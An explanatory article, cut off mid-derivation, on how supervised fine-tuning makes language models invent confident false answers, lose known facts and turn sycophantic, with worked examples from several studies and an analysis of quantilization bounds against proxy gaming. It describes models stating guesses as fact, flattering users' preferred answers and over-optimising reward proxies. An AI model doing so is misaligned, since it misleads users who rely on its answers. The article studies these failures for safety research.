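# Harms that supervised fine-tuning adds to a language model: hallucination, overconfidence and sycophancy

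## What supervised fine-tuning does, and why its side effects matter for safety bounds

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers take a language model that has already learned to predict text and train it on prompts paired with example answers until it produces answers like the examples. This teaches the model to answer questions and follow instructions, and it removes some harmful behaviour. It can also add harms by making the model give more false answers, be more confident than its accuracy supports, and become sycophantic, which means giving the answer the user seems to favour instead of the one it would otherwise give.

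These side effects matter to anyone who relies on a model's answers. They also matter for quantilization, a proposal for limiting the harm an AI system can do by having it pick among the outputs of a reference model. Its mathematical guarantee is only relative, capping harm at a multiple of the harm the reference model already does.

### One prompt through three stages

Training begins with pretraining. The developer runs the model over a very large body of text and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it assigns a higher probability to each next token (a word or piece of a word) in that text. The resulting pretrained model is good at continuing text, which is the only task it has been trained to do.

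OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) illustrates the problem with GPT-3, a pretrained model. In the published example, GPT-3 was given a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences, and it produced a list of similar requests to explain gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. This is a sensible continuation of a web page, since such a line could easily come from a list of exercises. Jan Leike, who headed alignment research at OpenAI at the time, gave much the same explanation in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022).

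SFT comes next. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write the answers it wanted the model to give, and assembled about 13,000 training prompts. For a prompt about the moon landing, a contractor would write a few plain sentences about astronauts, and training would make those sentences a more likely response to the prompt. After enough examples, the model answers new requests. A model that has had SFT on instructions and answers, but no later training, is called an instruction-tuned model.

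In the last stage, people compare answers instead of writing them. The contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. For example, an explanation of the moon landing that a child could follow would rank above one that went into orbital mechanics. Ouyang and colleagues trained a second model, the reward model, to predict these rankings. They then trained the instruction-tuned model to give answers that the reward model scored highly, using reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards outputs that earn a high score. InstructGPT's response to the moon landing prompt began "People went to the moon, and they took pictures of what they saw". A fully post-trained model is a released chat model that has had all of this training.

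Developers still work in roughly this order. *Olmo 3* (2025), which presents a family of fully open models, describes separate datasets for SFT, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. *Represented but misread* (2026) includes an exception, a version of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 whose developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained model, without SFT. The same study uses checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at the end of each stage. Checkpoints are valuable because comparing a pretrained model with a finished chat model cannot show which stage caused a change. Most of the headline results for InstructGPT are such comparisons.

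### What the loss function contains

During SFT, an optimisation procedure lowers a quantity called the loss. Write $x$ for a prompt, $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the tokens of the demonstrated answer, and $p_\theta$ for the probabilities that a model with parameters $\theta$ assigns. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, give the standard loss, which for a single example comes to

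$$L(\theta) = -\big[\log p_\theta(y_1 \mid x) + \log p_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) + \dots + \log p_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})\big].$$

The loss is the negative log-likelihood of the demonstrated answer, and training lowers its average over the dataset. A model writes one token at a time, so the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) sets out this step and explains that training makes the expert's answer a likely completion of the prompt, token by token.

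The formula has no term for whether the model knows the answer. Suppose a demonstration gives someone's birthday, and treat the date as a single token for simplicity. A pretrained model that has learned the date might give it a probability of 0.9, for a loss of about 0.1. A model with no information about the person might spread its probability evenly over 365 dates, for a loss of about 5.9. Training raises the probability of the demonstrated date in both cases, but the gradient on the date's score is larger in the second, because it grows as the model's probability for the date shrinks. Training also makes every other response less likely, including "I don't know", unless the person who wrote the demonstration chose those words.

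The contractor could look up the birthday, but the model has only its parameters. SFT is a form of behaviour cloning, in which a system learns to copy a demonstrator's outputs even when they depend on knowledge the system lacks. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) observe that a factual demonstration therefore both teaches the model how to answer and requires it to produce particular claims.

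A model can lower its loss on the birthday example by storing the new date or by becoming more likely to produce some date whenever a question asks for one. The second change would also affect its answers about people whose birthdays it never learned. The formula doesn't determine how much each change contributes, so we need experiments to resolve the dispute over SFT's side effects.

### Forgotten facts and invented answers

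A hallucination here means a false factual claim that a model states as true. Some apparent disagreements between researchers arise because they use the word for at least two different failures.

One failure is a forgotten fact, where the model answered a question correctly before fine-tuning but answers it wrongly afterwards. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, use the word hallucination only for this case. In one experiment, they taught models the locations of fictional places with city-like names. After learning that "Bergadena" is in Greece, a model may misplace a real city such as Milan, which it had correctly placed in Italy.

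The other is the invented answer, a specific false answer to a question whose answer the model never learned. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3, an open chat model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All were wrong, as his birthday is in autumn. The example cannot show which stage of training produced this behaviour, because DeepSeek-V3 had been through later training as well as pretraining.

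To tell forgotten facts from invented answers, a researcher has to establish what the pretrained model knew. Kaplan and colleagues asked the model each question 20 times, with different worked examples in the prompt each time. They counted a fact as known if the model answered correctly all 20 times and unknown if it never did, and they discarded the rest. A test for forgotten facts compares accuracy on known facts before and after fine-tuning. A test for invented answers measures how often the model states a specific falsehood about unknown facts when it could have declined to answer. A model can get worse on one of these tests without getting worse on the other.

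Kalai and colleagues argue that models learn to invent answers in pretraining, before SFT, even when the training text contains no errors, because some facts follow no pattern from which a model could infer them. Their analysis gives a rough lower bound on the error rate. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The question for SFT is how much it raises or lowers that rate.

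### Quantilizers and the cost bound

The size of that change matters a lot to quantilization. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the method in 2016 as an alternative to systems that always choose the highest-scoring action, because the score may leave out something people care about. *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of Taylor's work, gives the example of a system tasked with winning money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash.

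A quantilizer needs a base distribution, which gives each possible action $a$ a probability $\gamma(a)$, and a proxy, which is an imperfect score for how useful each action is. It ranks the actions by the proxy, keeps the best ones up to a total probability of $q$, and samples from those in proportion to $\gamma$. With $q = 0.1$, it samples from the top 10% of actions, measured by their probability under $\gamma$. With $q = 1$, it imitates the base distribution, and as $q$ shrinks towards zero, it approaches a maximizer of the proxy.

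For a language model, an action can be a whole answer. A developer could draw 1,000 answers to a prompt, score each one, and return one of the 100 highest-scoring answers at random.

Now let $c(a) \ge 0$ be the harm that an action does, and $Q(a)$ the probability that the quantilizer takes it. The actions it keeps had a total probability of $q$, so making their probabilities add up to one means dividing by $q$. An action that straddles the cut-off gets less than this, and an action below it gets nothing. The cost bound follows in two lines:

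$$Q(a) \le \frac{\gamma(a)}{q} \quad \text{for every action } a,$$

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_\gamma[c].$$

No action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely, so expected harm grows by a factor of at most $1/q$. If the base distribution produces some harmful answer once in 10,000 draws, a quantilizer produces it at most once in 1,000 draws with $q = 0.1$, and at most once in 100 with $q = 0.01$.

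The proof never uses the content of $c$, so the guarantee can cover harms that nobody has specified or even thought of. This is the main attraction of the method. However, *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee disappears if the part of an action's value that the proxy misses can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad. Ordinary behaviour might then contain large hidden harms offset by equally large hidden benefits, and a quantilizer could keep the harms while discarding the benefits. Repeated choices also weaken the guarantee, since two separate choices at $q = 0.1$ can make a harmful pair of actions 100 times as likely. This is one reason to treat a whole answer as the action instead of each token.

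The bound is also less informative when the starting rate is high. If the base distribution gives false answers to 20% of questions, the ceiling at $q = 0.1$ is 200%, which rules out nothing. The worst case can also be realistic, since invented answers may well cluster in the top tenth of the ranking if the proxy favours confident, detailed answers.

### The instruction-tuned model as a base distribution

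An instruction-tuned model looks like a natural choice for $\gamma$. MIRI suggests weighting actions by how likely a human is to perform them, and SFT fits a model to human demonstrations. Carey similarly built quantilizers for simple control tasks and a video game by behaviour cloning on recorded play.

An instruction-tuned model is also a more useful base for a quantilizer than a pretrained one. Suppose that only one in 1,000 of a pretrained model's continuations explains the moon landing. To return an explanation reliably, a quantilizer would need $q$ near 0.001, and its ceiling on harm would be 1,000 times the base rate. If nine in ten of an instruction-tuned model's outputs explain it, $q = 0.1$ leaves plenty of good answers to choose from. A fully post-trained model answers better still, but reinforcement learning has already optimised it towards a proxy, and quantilizers are meant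 to limit that kind of optimisation. To prevent over-optimisation of the reward, Ouyang and colleagues penalised drift from the instruction-tuned model during reinforcement learning. Their penalty limits average drift but does not cap how much likelier any single answer can become, so it does not provide a quantilizer's bound on harm.

The weak point is the step from the demonstrators to the model that imitates them. Contractors who look up their facts may rarely state a falsehood, while a model that has learned their writing style but not what they know may do so often. The bound applies to the model's distribution, so the contractors' care doesn't help if the model didn't learn it.

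The question is whether an instruction-tuned model has lower expected harm than the pretrained model on every harm dimension (each kind of cost, measured separately) that a safety bound has to cover. An average improvement would not be enough. If SFT made toxic text rarer but raised some dangerous falsehood from one in 10,000 answers to one in 1,000, the ceiling on that falsehood at $q = 0.1$ would rise to one in 100.

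Early evidence suggests that post-training can reduce one harm without reducing others. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT produced somewhat less toxic text than GPT-3 but was no less biased. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) describes post-training as reducing hallucination but somewhat worsening calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Both observations concern post-training as a whole, so they do not isolate the effect of SFT.

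Researchers explain that share in three ways. Becker and colleagues argue that SFT teaches a model to guess, because demonstrations that go beyond its knowledge reward plausible answers when it should have refused. Kaplan and colleagues attribute the damage to new facts, which disturb stored facts about similar subjects during training. A more favourable view, which results like OpenAI's can support, is that SFT lowers harm overall and that developers can avoid its side effects with better data and training methods.

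## The view that imitating answers teaches a model to guess

The claim that SFT teaches a model to guess began as an argument about behaviour cloning in general. Researchers had developed it by 2021, and it reached a wider audience in 2023, when a ChatGPT developer used it to explain why chat models make things up. Controlled experiments from 2024 support the argument for questions a model can't answer, but it is less clear that guessing explains why fine-tuned models also lose facts they used to know.

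### Copying someone who knows more

Suppose a contractor is asked where an obscure composer was born. The contractor looks her up, finds a page that gives her birthplace as Prague, and writes "She was born in Prague." During training, the model gets the question and the answer, but not the page. To imitate the contractor on similar new questions, it has to predict what someone who had looked up the answer would write.

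Let $h$ be the hidden information, here the birthplace on the page, and let $x$ be the answer. The best prediction available to the model is

$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)\,P(h).$$

$P(h)$ is the model's prior, the probability it gives each possible birthplace without seeing the page. $P(x \mid h)$ is the probability that the contractor writes $x$ after reading $h$. Sampling an answer from this distribution is the same as drawing a birthplace at random from the prior and then writing what the contractor would have written after reading it on the page. Since the contractor would have stated the birthplace without hedging, the model states its random draw that way too.

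Suppose the composer's name and dates suggest Vienna with a probability of 50%, Prague with 30% and Budapest with 20%, and that contractors state the birthplace they found 98% of the time and write "I'm not sure" the other 2%. The formula then gives Vienna 0.98 × 0.5 = 49%, Prague 29.4% and Budapest 19.6%, with 2% left for "I'm not sure". If the prior is accurate across many such composers, the model names the right city 0.98 × (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²), or about 37%, of the time. It names a wrong city about 61% of the time, although the contractors never did. For a quantilizer that sampled from this perfect imitator at $q = 0.1$, the upper bound on the probability of a false birthplace would be 61% divided by 0.1, which is above 100% and so gives no protection.

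More training on the same kind of data can't fix this, because the imitator's loss is already as low as it can go without access to the page. A more cautious model might answer "I'm not sure" 60% of the time and divide the other 40% among the three cities in the same proportions. Its average loss on the contractors' answers would be about 1.92, against 1.11 for the perfect imitator, so training would push it towards guessing.

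The imitator is well calibrated in one sense, because it gives "Vienna" a probability of 49% and contractors write "Vienna" 49% of the time. But a user usually sees only one sampled sentence, worded as confidently as if someone had checked it.

In principle, a developer could close the gap by putting everything the contractor knew into the prompt. This is rarely practical because people rely on so much unstated knowledge, and if the developer leaves something out, the model's output won't reveal the omission. The contractor may also have skills that the model lacks. For example, a contractor who is good at mental arithmetic will seldom use a calculator, and a model that copies this habit without the skill will get more sums wrong.

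A model can also know more than its demonstrator, in which case it may learn to ask for information it doesn't need, or to give a worse answer than it could. The same model might be overconfident on one subject and underconfident on another. A more capable model would still have this problem, because SFT would train it to match the demonstrator's behaviour whether or not the two know the same things.

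### From behaviour cloning to chat models

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and the lead developer of ChatGPT, applied the argument to chat models in a public lecture at the University of California, Berkeley, on 19 April 2023 (Berkeley News, *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*). According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Schulman compared a pretrained model to a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts. In this analogy, fine-tuning teaches the model a function that reads the graph and outputs answers.

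He gave two examples. A training set might include a question about the genre of *Star Wars*, with "Sci-Fi" as the answer. If the model already has this fact, it learns to output facts it has. The set might also include a question about the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, with "Solo" as the answer. If that answer was missing from the pretraining data, the model learns to guess a title. Both answers are correct, so checking the dataset for errors won't reveal the problem. The people who write the answers usually don't know which facts the model has.

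In *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg (2023) spelled out Schulman's argument and where it applies. He said it concerns only questions that call on a model's own knowledge, not creative writing or tasks where the user supplies the text, such as summaries. When a model lacks the answer to a knowledge question, he argued, training may lead it either to memorise that question and its answer, which is harmless but of little use for answering other questions, or to generalise from the example and learn to make things up.

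Goldberg wrote that this argument "provably holds", unlike other reasons for doubting SFT. He found the objection that SFT penalises a model for wording a correct answer differently from the demonstrator unconvincing, because SFT works well in practice. But his claim of proof is too strong, because the loss function does not determine how much a model generalises rather than memorises.

Commenters on his post raised other doubts. One called the argument handwavy and pointed out that OpenAI's results for InstructGPT seemed to show SFT reducing hallucination. Another noticed that Schulman treats the stored facts as fixed, as though fine-tuning changed only the last few layers of the network. But developers often update every parameter, in which case training on the Han Solo question might simply teach the model that the film is called *Solo*.

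By this argument, training a model on a stronger model's outputs can also teach it to guess. This was a popular shortcut in 2023, when the Alpaca recipe showed how to fine-tune a small model on answers from an OpenAI model. Schulman predicted that the small model would learn to follow instructions but also to hallucinate more, because it had less knowledge than ChatGPT. Goldberg added that it might learn to refuse questions it could have answered. ChatGPT's refusals reflect the limits of its own knowledge, and a model with different knowledge should refuse different questions. Choosing a more truthful teacher model therefore doesn't solve the problem, and choosing one with much more knowledge could make it worse.

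Schulman and Goldberg both proposed reinforcement learning as a remedy. Schulman thought that language models could often tell whether they knew the answer, at least for simple questions. He argued that SFT could teach a model phrases for expressing doubt, but that reinforcement learning would have to teach it when to use them. Goldberg suggested a large reward for correct answers, a modest one for "I don't know" and a heavy penalty for mistakes. He warned that this would be hard to get right. He also warned that reinforcement learning can't encourage a response the model never produces, so some SFT on refusals might have to come first.

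### Blind guesses on unfamiliar questions

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested what a fine-tuned model does with a question it knows nothing about. They proposed that it falls back on a "blind guess", the one response that would have worked best across all the unfamiliar examples in its fine-tuning data:

$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{(x_i,\, s_i) \in D_{\text{unf}}} L(P, s_i).$$

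$D_{\text{unf}}$ is the set of unfamiliar examples, $s_i$ is the target answer to question $x_i$, and $L$ is the loss. The distribution $P$ doesn't depend on $x_i$, so the model makes the same guess whatever the question. For SFT, the loss is lowest when $P$ matches how often each answer appears among the targets. If the answers to 100 unfamiliar questions are 50 Bs and 50 Cs, a model that gives B and C a probability of 50% each has an average loss of 0.69. Giving A, B, C and D 25% each raises the loss to 1.39.

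This calculation is the same as in the composer example, where the composer's name and dates made some cities more likely than others, but this question gives the model no such clues. Its best prior is therefore the frequency of each answer in the training data.

Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's pretrained model Llama 2 7B on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. They counted a question as unfamiliar if the pretrained model, given a few worked examples, assigned the correct letter a probability below about 70%. Half of the fine-tuning questions were familiar and half unfamiliar. In one version of the data, the target answers were spread evenly over the four letters. In another, answers to familiar questions were spread evenly, but answers to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C.

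Both fine-tuned models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the model trained on evenly spread answers moved towards 25% for each letter, and the other moved towards 50% B and 50% C. This happened whichever letter was correct, so the second model shifted its probability to B and C even when the right answer was A or D. The training runs were otherwise identical, so the answers to the unfamiliar training examples must have caused the difference.

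They ran a similar test with TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short answers. This time a question counted as unfamiliar if more than six of 12 sampled answers were wrong. One model trained on the true answer to every question, and it gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. Another trained on "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions and true answers for the rest, and it said "I don't know" more often as the questions became less familiar. A third trained on just as many "I don't know" answers, but these were not limited to unfamiliar questions. It refused familiar and unfamiliar questions at about the same rate.

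The study's most informative comparison is between the two models that learned to refuse, because they had equal practice at writing "I don't know" but only one used it where it was needed. That model could do this on new questions only if the network already distinguished familiar questions from unfamiliar ones, as Schulman had suggested. He and Goldberg doubted that SFT could teach a model when to refuse, because the people writing the answers can't see what the model has learned. Kang and colleagues avoided this problem by testing the pretrained model on each question before choosing the target answer.

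They also tried reinforcement learning, the remedy Schulman and Goldberg preferred, and found that its success depended on the reward. A correct answer always earned 2 points and a wrong one always lost 3. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions if refusing also lost 3 points, but increasingly refused if refusing scored zero. A random guess among four letters averages 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 points, which is better than −3 but worse than zero. When refusing scores zero, answering is better on average only if the chance of being right is above 60%. The researchers had first used SFT to teach the models to refuse 40% or 50% of questions, so that there were refusals to reinforce.

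Longer answers gave similar results. Kang and colleagues trained Llama 2 to describe films and books using the first sentence of each Wikipedia entry. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, a television puppet show, the SFT model described a small yellow dog called Sam who lives with a boy named Jimmy. On average, 45% of the claims in its plot descriptions were true. Its answers to unfamiliar questions contained about as much detail as its other answers, but more of the detail was false.

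Reinforcement learning raised the share of true facts to 54% when the reward model was trained on graded GPT-3.5 answers, and to 80% when it was trained on graded answers from Llama 2 itself. GPT-3.5's answers can contain true claims that a reward model built on Llama 2 cannot verify. Training on those answers can teach the reward model to score unfamiliar claims highly. This is another form of the problem with copying a stronger model. Llama 2's answers about unfamiliar subjects were mostly wrong, so training on them taught the reward model to give such claims low scores.

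This evidence shows that fine-tuning data can determine what a model does when it doesn't know the answer. It doesn't show that SFT makes invented answers more common, because Kang and colleagues compared fine-tuned models with one another and not with the pretrained model. Kalai and colleagues argue that a pretrained model already guesses. If so, ordinary SFT might preserve a habit that better training answers could have removed, which would be a less serious harm than creating the habit. Kang and colleagues also explain only what happens with entirely unfamiliar questions, and leave partly familiar ones to later work.

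### Training on facts the model does not know

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) asked whether fine-tuning a pretrained model on new facts makes it worse at recalling the facts it already has. They used PaLM 2-S, the middle of five sizes in a family of Google models. Their questions came from EntityQuestions, a dataset of questions such as "Where is Paris located?" made from entries in the Wikidata database.

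First they sorted the questions by how well the pretrained model knew the answers, using a method they called SliCK. For each question they wrote 10 prompts, each with four different worked examples. Each prompt produced one greedy answer, which takes the likeliest token at every step, and 16 answers with some randomness. This came to 170 attempts per question and more than 15 million in all. They used the attempts to define four categories:

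| Category | Result with the pretrained model | Example | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | The greedy answer is correct with every prompt | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | The greedy answer is correct with some prompts | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | The greedy answer is never correct, but a random one sometimes is | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (journalist) | 17% |
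| Unknown | No answer is ever correct | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

The sorting seems to have worked well. After fine-tuning, no version of the model answered more than 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly, so the model can have learned few of those facts before fine-tuning. The researchers considered using fictional facts, which a model certainly hasn't learned, but worried that these would affect the model differently from real ones. A false birthplace for Barack Obama, for example, could overwrite a fact the model already has instead of adding a new one.

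They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of Unknown facts, and fine-tuned all the model's parameters for 50 epochs (passes through the data), by which point the model had learned every example. They also recorded its accuracy at early stopping, the point where it did best on a separate set of questions, usually after five to 10 epochs. No person, place or other entity in the test questions appeared in the fine-tuning data, so the model had to answer from what it had learned in pretraining.

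The model learned Unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, so at early stopping it had learned most of the known examples but few of the Unknown ones. Removing the Unknown facts from the training data made almost no difference to test accuracy at that point. After 50 epochs, the models trained with Unknown facts did worse than those trained without them, and the gap grew with the share of Unknown facts. Long training did little damage by itself, since accuracy barely fell when every training fact was known.

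The contrast is clearest when each training set contains only one category of fact. The figures below show the percentage of questions answered correctly, first on the whole test and then on HighlyKnown questions alone. Overall accuracy is low throughout because about a third of the test questions were Unknown.

| Facts used in training | All questions, early stopping | All questions, 50 epochs | HighlyKnown, early stopping | HighlyKnown, 50 epochs |
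|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |
| Natural mixture | 43.5 | 41.8 | 98.0 | 95.5 |

When the model was fine-tuned only on Unknown facts, overall accuracy fell from 37.5% to 25.8% between early stopping and the end of training. Accuracy on HighlyKnown questions, which the pretrained model had answered correctly with every prompt, fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. That drop accounts for more than nine of the 12 points lost overall. The model trained on the natural mixture, in which over a third of the facts were Unknown, lost less than two points.

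Training on MaybeKnown facts gave higher overall accuracy than training on HighlyKnown facts, even though HighlyKnown facts were the safest. The improvement came from other MaybeKnown questions, of which the model answered 69.9% correctly at early stopping, against 60.1% after training on HighlyKnown facts. A model can apparently learn to retrieve facts it recalls only unreliably. A developer who trained a model only on facts it already recalled every time would lose this benefit.

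Gekhman and colleagues summarised the course of training with a linear fit. After each epoch they counted the known facts ($N_{\text{kn}}$) and Unknown facts ($N_{\text{unk}}$) that the model had learned to answer, and divided each count by the size of the training set, $|D|$:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{kn}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unk}}}{|D|}.$$

Suppose that half the facts in a training set are known and half are Unknown, and that at early stopping the model has learned 90% of the known facts and 10% of the Unknown ones. These make up 0.45 and 0.05 of the training set, so the formula predicts an accuracy of 36.9 + 3.3 − 0.4 = 39.8%. Once the model has learned everything, both shares are 0.5, and the predicted accuracy is 36.9 + 3.65 − 4.15 = 36.4%. Learning the remaining facts therefore lowers predicted accuracy by more than three points, even though some of them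 were known.

The measured figures for a half-and-half set were 43.0% and 38.8%, so the formula predicts roughly the right fall but underestimates both levels. Across all the training sets and epochs, it accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.86). This fit shows only correlation. The comparison between training with and without the Unknown facts is better evidence that those facts caused the damage.

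These results also help address the doubt about Schulman's knowledge graph. Gekhman and colleagues updated every parameter, and the model eventually stored the new facts, as the commenter on Goldberg's post had expected, but it still became less accurate on other questions. Kang and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones, and their models still made blind guesses. So neither problem depends on one way of updating the network.

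### Whether guessing explains the lost facts

Gekhman and colleagues held seven relations, or types of fact, out of training. A model might learn where places are located, for example, and then be tested on who founded a company. Learning Unknown facts also hurt performance on the held-out relations. In the linear fit for these questions, the penalty for learning Unknown facts was 3.0 instead of 8.3, and the benefit of learning known facts was 3.2 instead of 7.3.

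The researchers took this as support for a behavioural explanation. New facts about locations shouldn't have much to do with stored facts about founders, but a learned habit of giving answers that the model's existing knowledge doesn't support could affect both. The smaller penalty doesn't count against this explanation, because the benefit of known facts shrank by a similar proportion, and a habit learned on one type of question might well carry over only partly to another.

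One reason for caution is that the experiment measured forgotten facts, while the argument from behaviour cloning predicts invented answers. A wrong answer to an Unknown question scores zero before and after fine-tuning, so the accuracy figures can't show whether the model became more likely to guess. After training on the half-and-half set, the model answered every test question, but its training examples contained no refusals, such as "I don't know", for it to copy. Gekhman and colleagues also didn't try to determine whether the network had lost a forgotten fact or still stored it but no longer produced it.

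The other reason is the timing of the harm. Goldberg thought that memorising an unknown answer would be harmless and that generalising from it would cause the harm. Gekhman and colleagues found almost no harm while most of the Unknown facts were still unlearned, and growing harm as the model memorised them. The behavioural explanation could account for this if each memorised fact also strengthens the habit of answering without knowledge. But the timing is at least as easy to explain if storing new facts disturbs old ones.

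Another of their experiments fits either explanation. They replaced the answer to every Unknown question in the half-and-half set with "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions at early stopping and 55.6% after 50 epochs, and 61.8% of those answers were correct at both points. With the original answers, its accuracy had fallen from 43.0% to 38.8%. This could support the behavioural explanation, because the new labels removed the encouragement to guess, but they also removed the unfamiliar facts.

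At early stopping, relabelling reduced the share of all test questions that the model answered wrongly from 57% to about 22%. It also made the model less helpful, lowering the share answered correctly from 43% to about 36%. For a quantilizer with $q = 0.5$, the drop in wrong answers would lower the upper limit on false answers from 114%, which rules out nothing, to about 45%.

Both studies date from 2024 and used models from 2023. Gekhman and colleagues tested only PaLM 2, on short questions with no other tasks mixed in, and they note that filtering out Unknown facts still needs testing on longer answers. Kaplan and colleagues reproduced the basic effect in 2026 with versions of Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, but they attribute it to interference between similar facts rather than a learned habit of guessing.

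## The view that learning new facts damages old ones

Kaplan and colleagues argue that a network stores new facts in the same parameters as old ones, so learning the location of one place can change its answer about another. The idea comes from continual learning, the study of how neural networks lose earlier skills and knowledge when they train on something new.

### Accuracy rises and then falls

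The researchers fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, an open model from Alibaba, on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts from EntityQuestions. The facts were of four kinds: the country a place is in, the capital of a country or state, the language of an artistic work, and the country an artistic work came from. They held back other known facts of the same kinds and tested the model on them throughout training.

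In the first one or two epochs, the model learned the question-and-answer format, and its accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93%. It then began to learn the unknown facts, and this accuracy fell to 78%. Accuracy levelled off once the model had learned about 95% of the unknown facts and stopped learning more.

A second model was trained only on the known facts, and its accuracy on the held-out facts stayed stable and ended at 96%, so the unknown facts caused the fall, not fine-tuning itself. Larger models behaved the same way. Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B ended at 85% to 86% with the unknown facts in their training data and at 95% to 97% without them.

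On these questions, the unknown facts raised the smaller model's rate of wrong answers from about 4% to 22%. At 22%, a quantilizer's cost bound with $q = 0.1$ is too loose to rule anything out.

Accuracy fell more on facts that the model knew less well, dropping from about 64% to 43% on those it had recalled with some prompts but not others. On barely known facts, which the model had never given as its most likely answer, accuracy started at about 15% to 17%. It ended at about 14% after training on the mixture, but at only 4% to 5% after training on known facts alone. New facts can't explain the larger drop, because that training included none. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that practice on easily recalled facts may make the others harder to retrieve. Training only on known facts therefore protects a model's recall of facts it already recalls reliably, but may worsen its recall of those it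 retrieves with difficulty.

### Invented places and random identifiers

The curve shows that learning new facts causes the damage, but not how. A habit of guessing, a shortage of storage space, or interference between similar facts could each produce the same curve. To separate these explanations, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model which countries made-up places were in and varied only the places' names.

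The researchers made some names resemble real ones by recombining pieces of real place names, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Other places had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The researchers assigned each place a real country at random, kept the countries about equally common, and used the same question template throughout. The training sets contained from 1,000 to 1,000,000 new facts.

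The model learned all the new facts in every version. With a million name-like places, its accuracy on held-out real places fell 39 points from its peak. With identifiers, accuracy fell by 0 to 4 points at every scale.

This counts against the other two explanations. The model knew no more about the identifiers than about the name-like places, so training on either should have taught it a general habit of answering without knowledge. If the network had been running out of capacity, a million identifiers should have displaced about as many old facts as a million names.

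Kaplan and colleagues then tested names between the two extremes, which they made by replacing one or two pieces of each name-like name with pieces of the kind used in identifiers. They trained on 10,000 facts of each type. Before fine-tuning, they had used cosine similarity to measure how closely the model's internal representation of each type of name resembled its representations of real cities. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

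| New names | Average similarity to real cities | Loss on held-out facts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Name-like, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Name-like, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The losses rise in the same order as the similarities, and fine-tuning can't have created that order, because it was already present in the pretrained model. What the model learned about the places made little difference to the loss. In a further test with a million facts, the researchers replaced the real countries with invented names or random labels, and the loss stayed between 38 and 41 points for name-like places and at about 4 points for identifiers.

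They also tracked how far the representations of held-out cities moved during training. With both types of name, the representations shifted by about 5% in the first epoch, as the model learned the format. After that, the representations stopped moving in the model trained on identifiers but drifted to about 11% in the model trained on name-like places.

### How a new fact changes an old answer

To explain why similar names do more damage, Kaplan and colleagues describe the network as an associative memory, a store that pairs keys with answers. The key $k_x$ is the vector that represents a subject $x$, such as Milan. Each possible answer $y$, such as Italy, has its own vector $u_y$. If $f(x)$ is the stored answer for $x$, the whole memory is a single matrix,

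$$W = \sum_x u_{f(x)}\,k_x^\top,$$

and the score of answer $y$ for subject $x$ is

$$s_y(x) = u_y^\top W k_x.$$

The model gives the answer with the highest score.

Now suppose that SFT takes one training step on a new fact with subject $x_j$ and answer $a_j$. If the keys stay fixed, the step adds

$$\Delta W = \eta\,(u_{a_j} - \bar u_j)\,k_{x_j}^\top.$$

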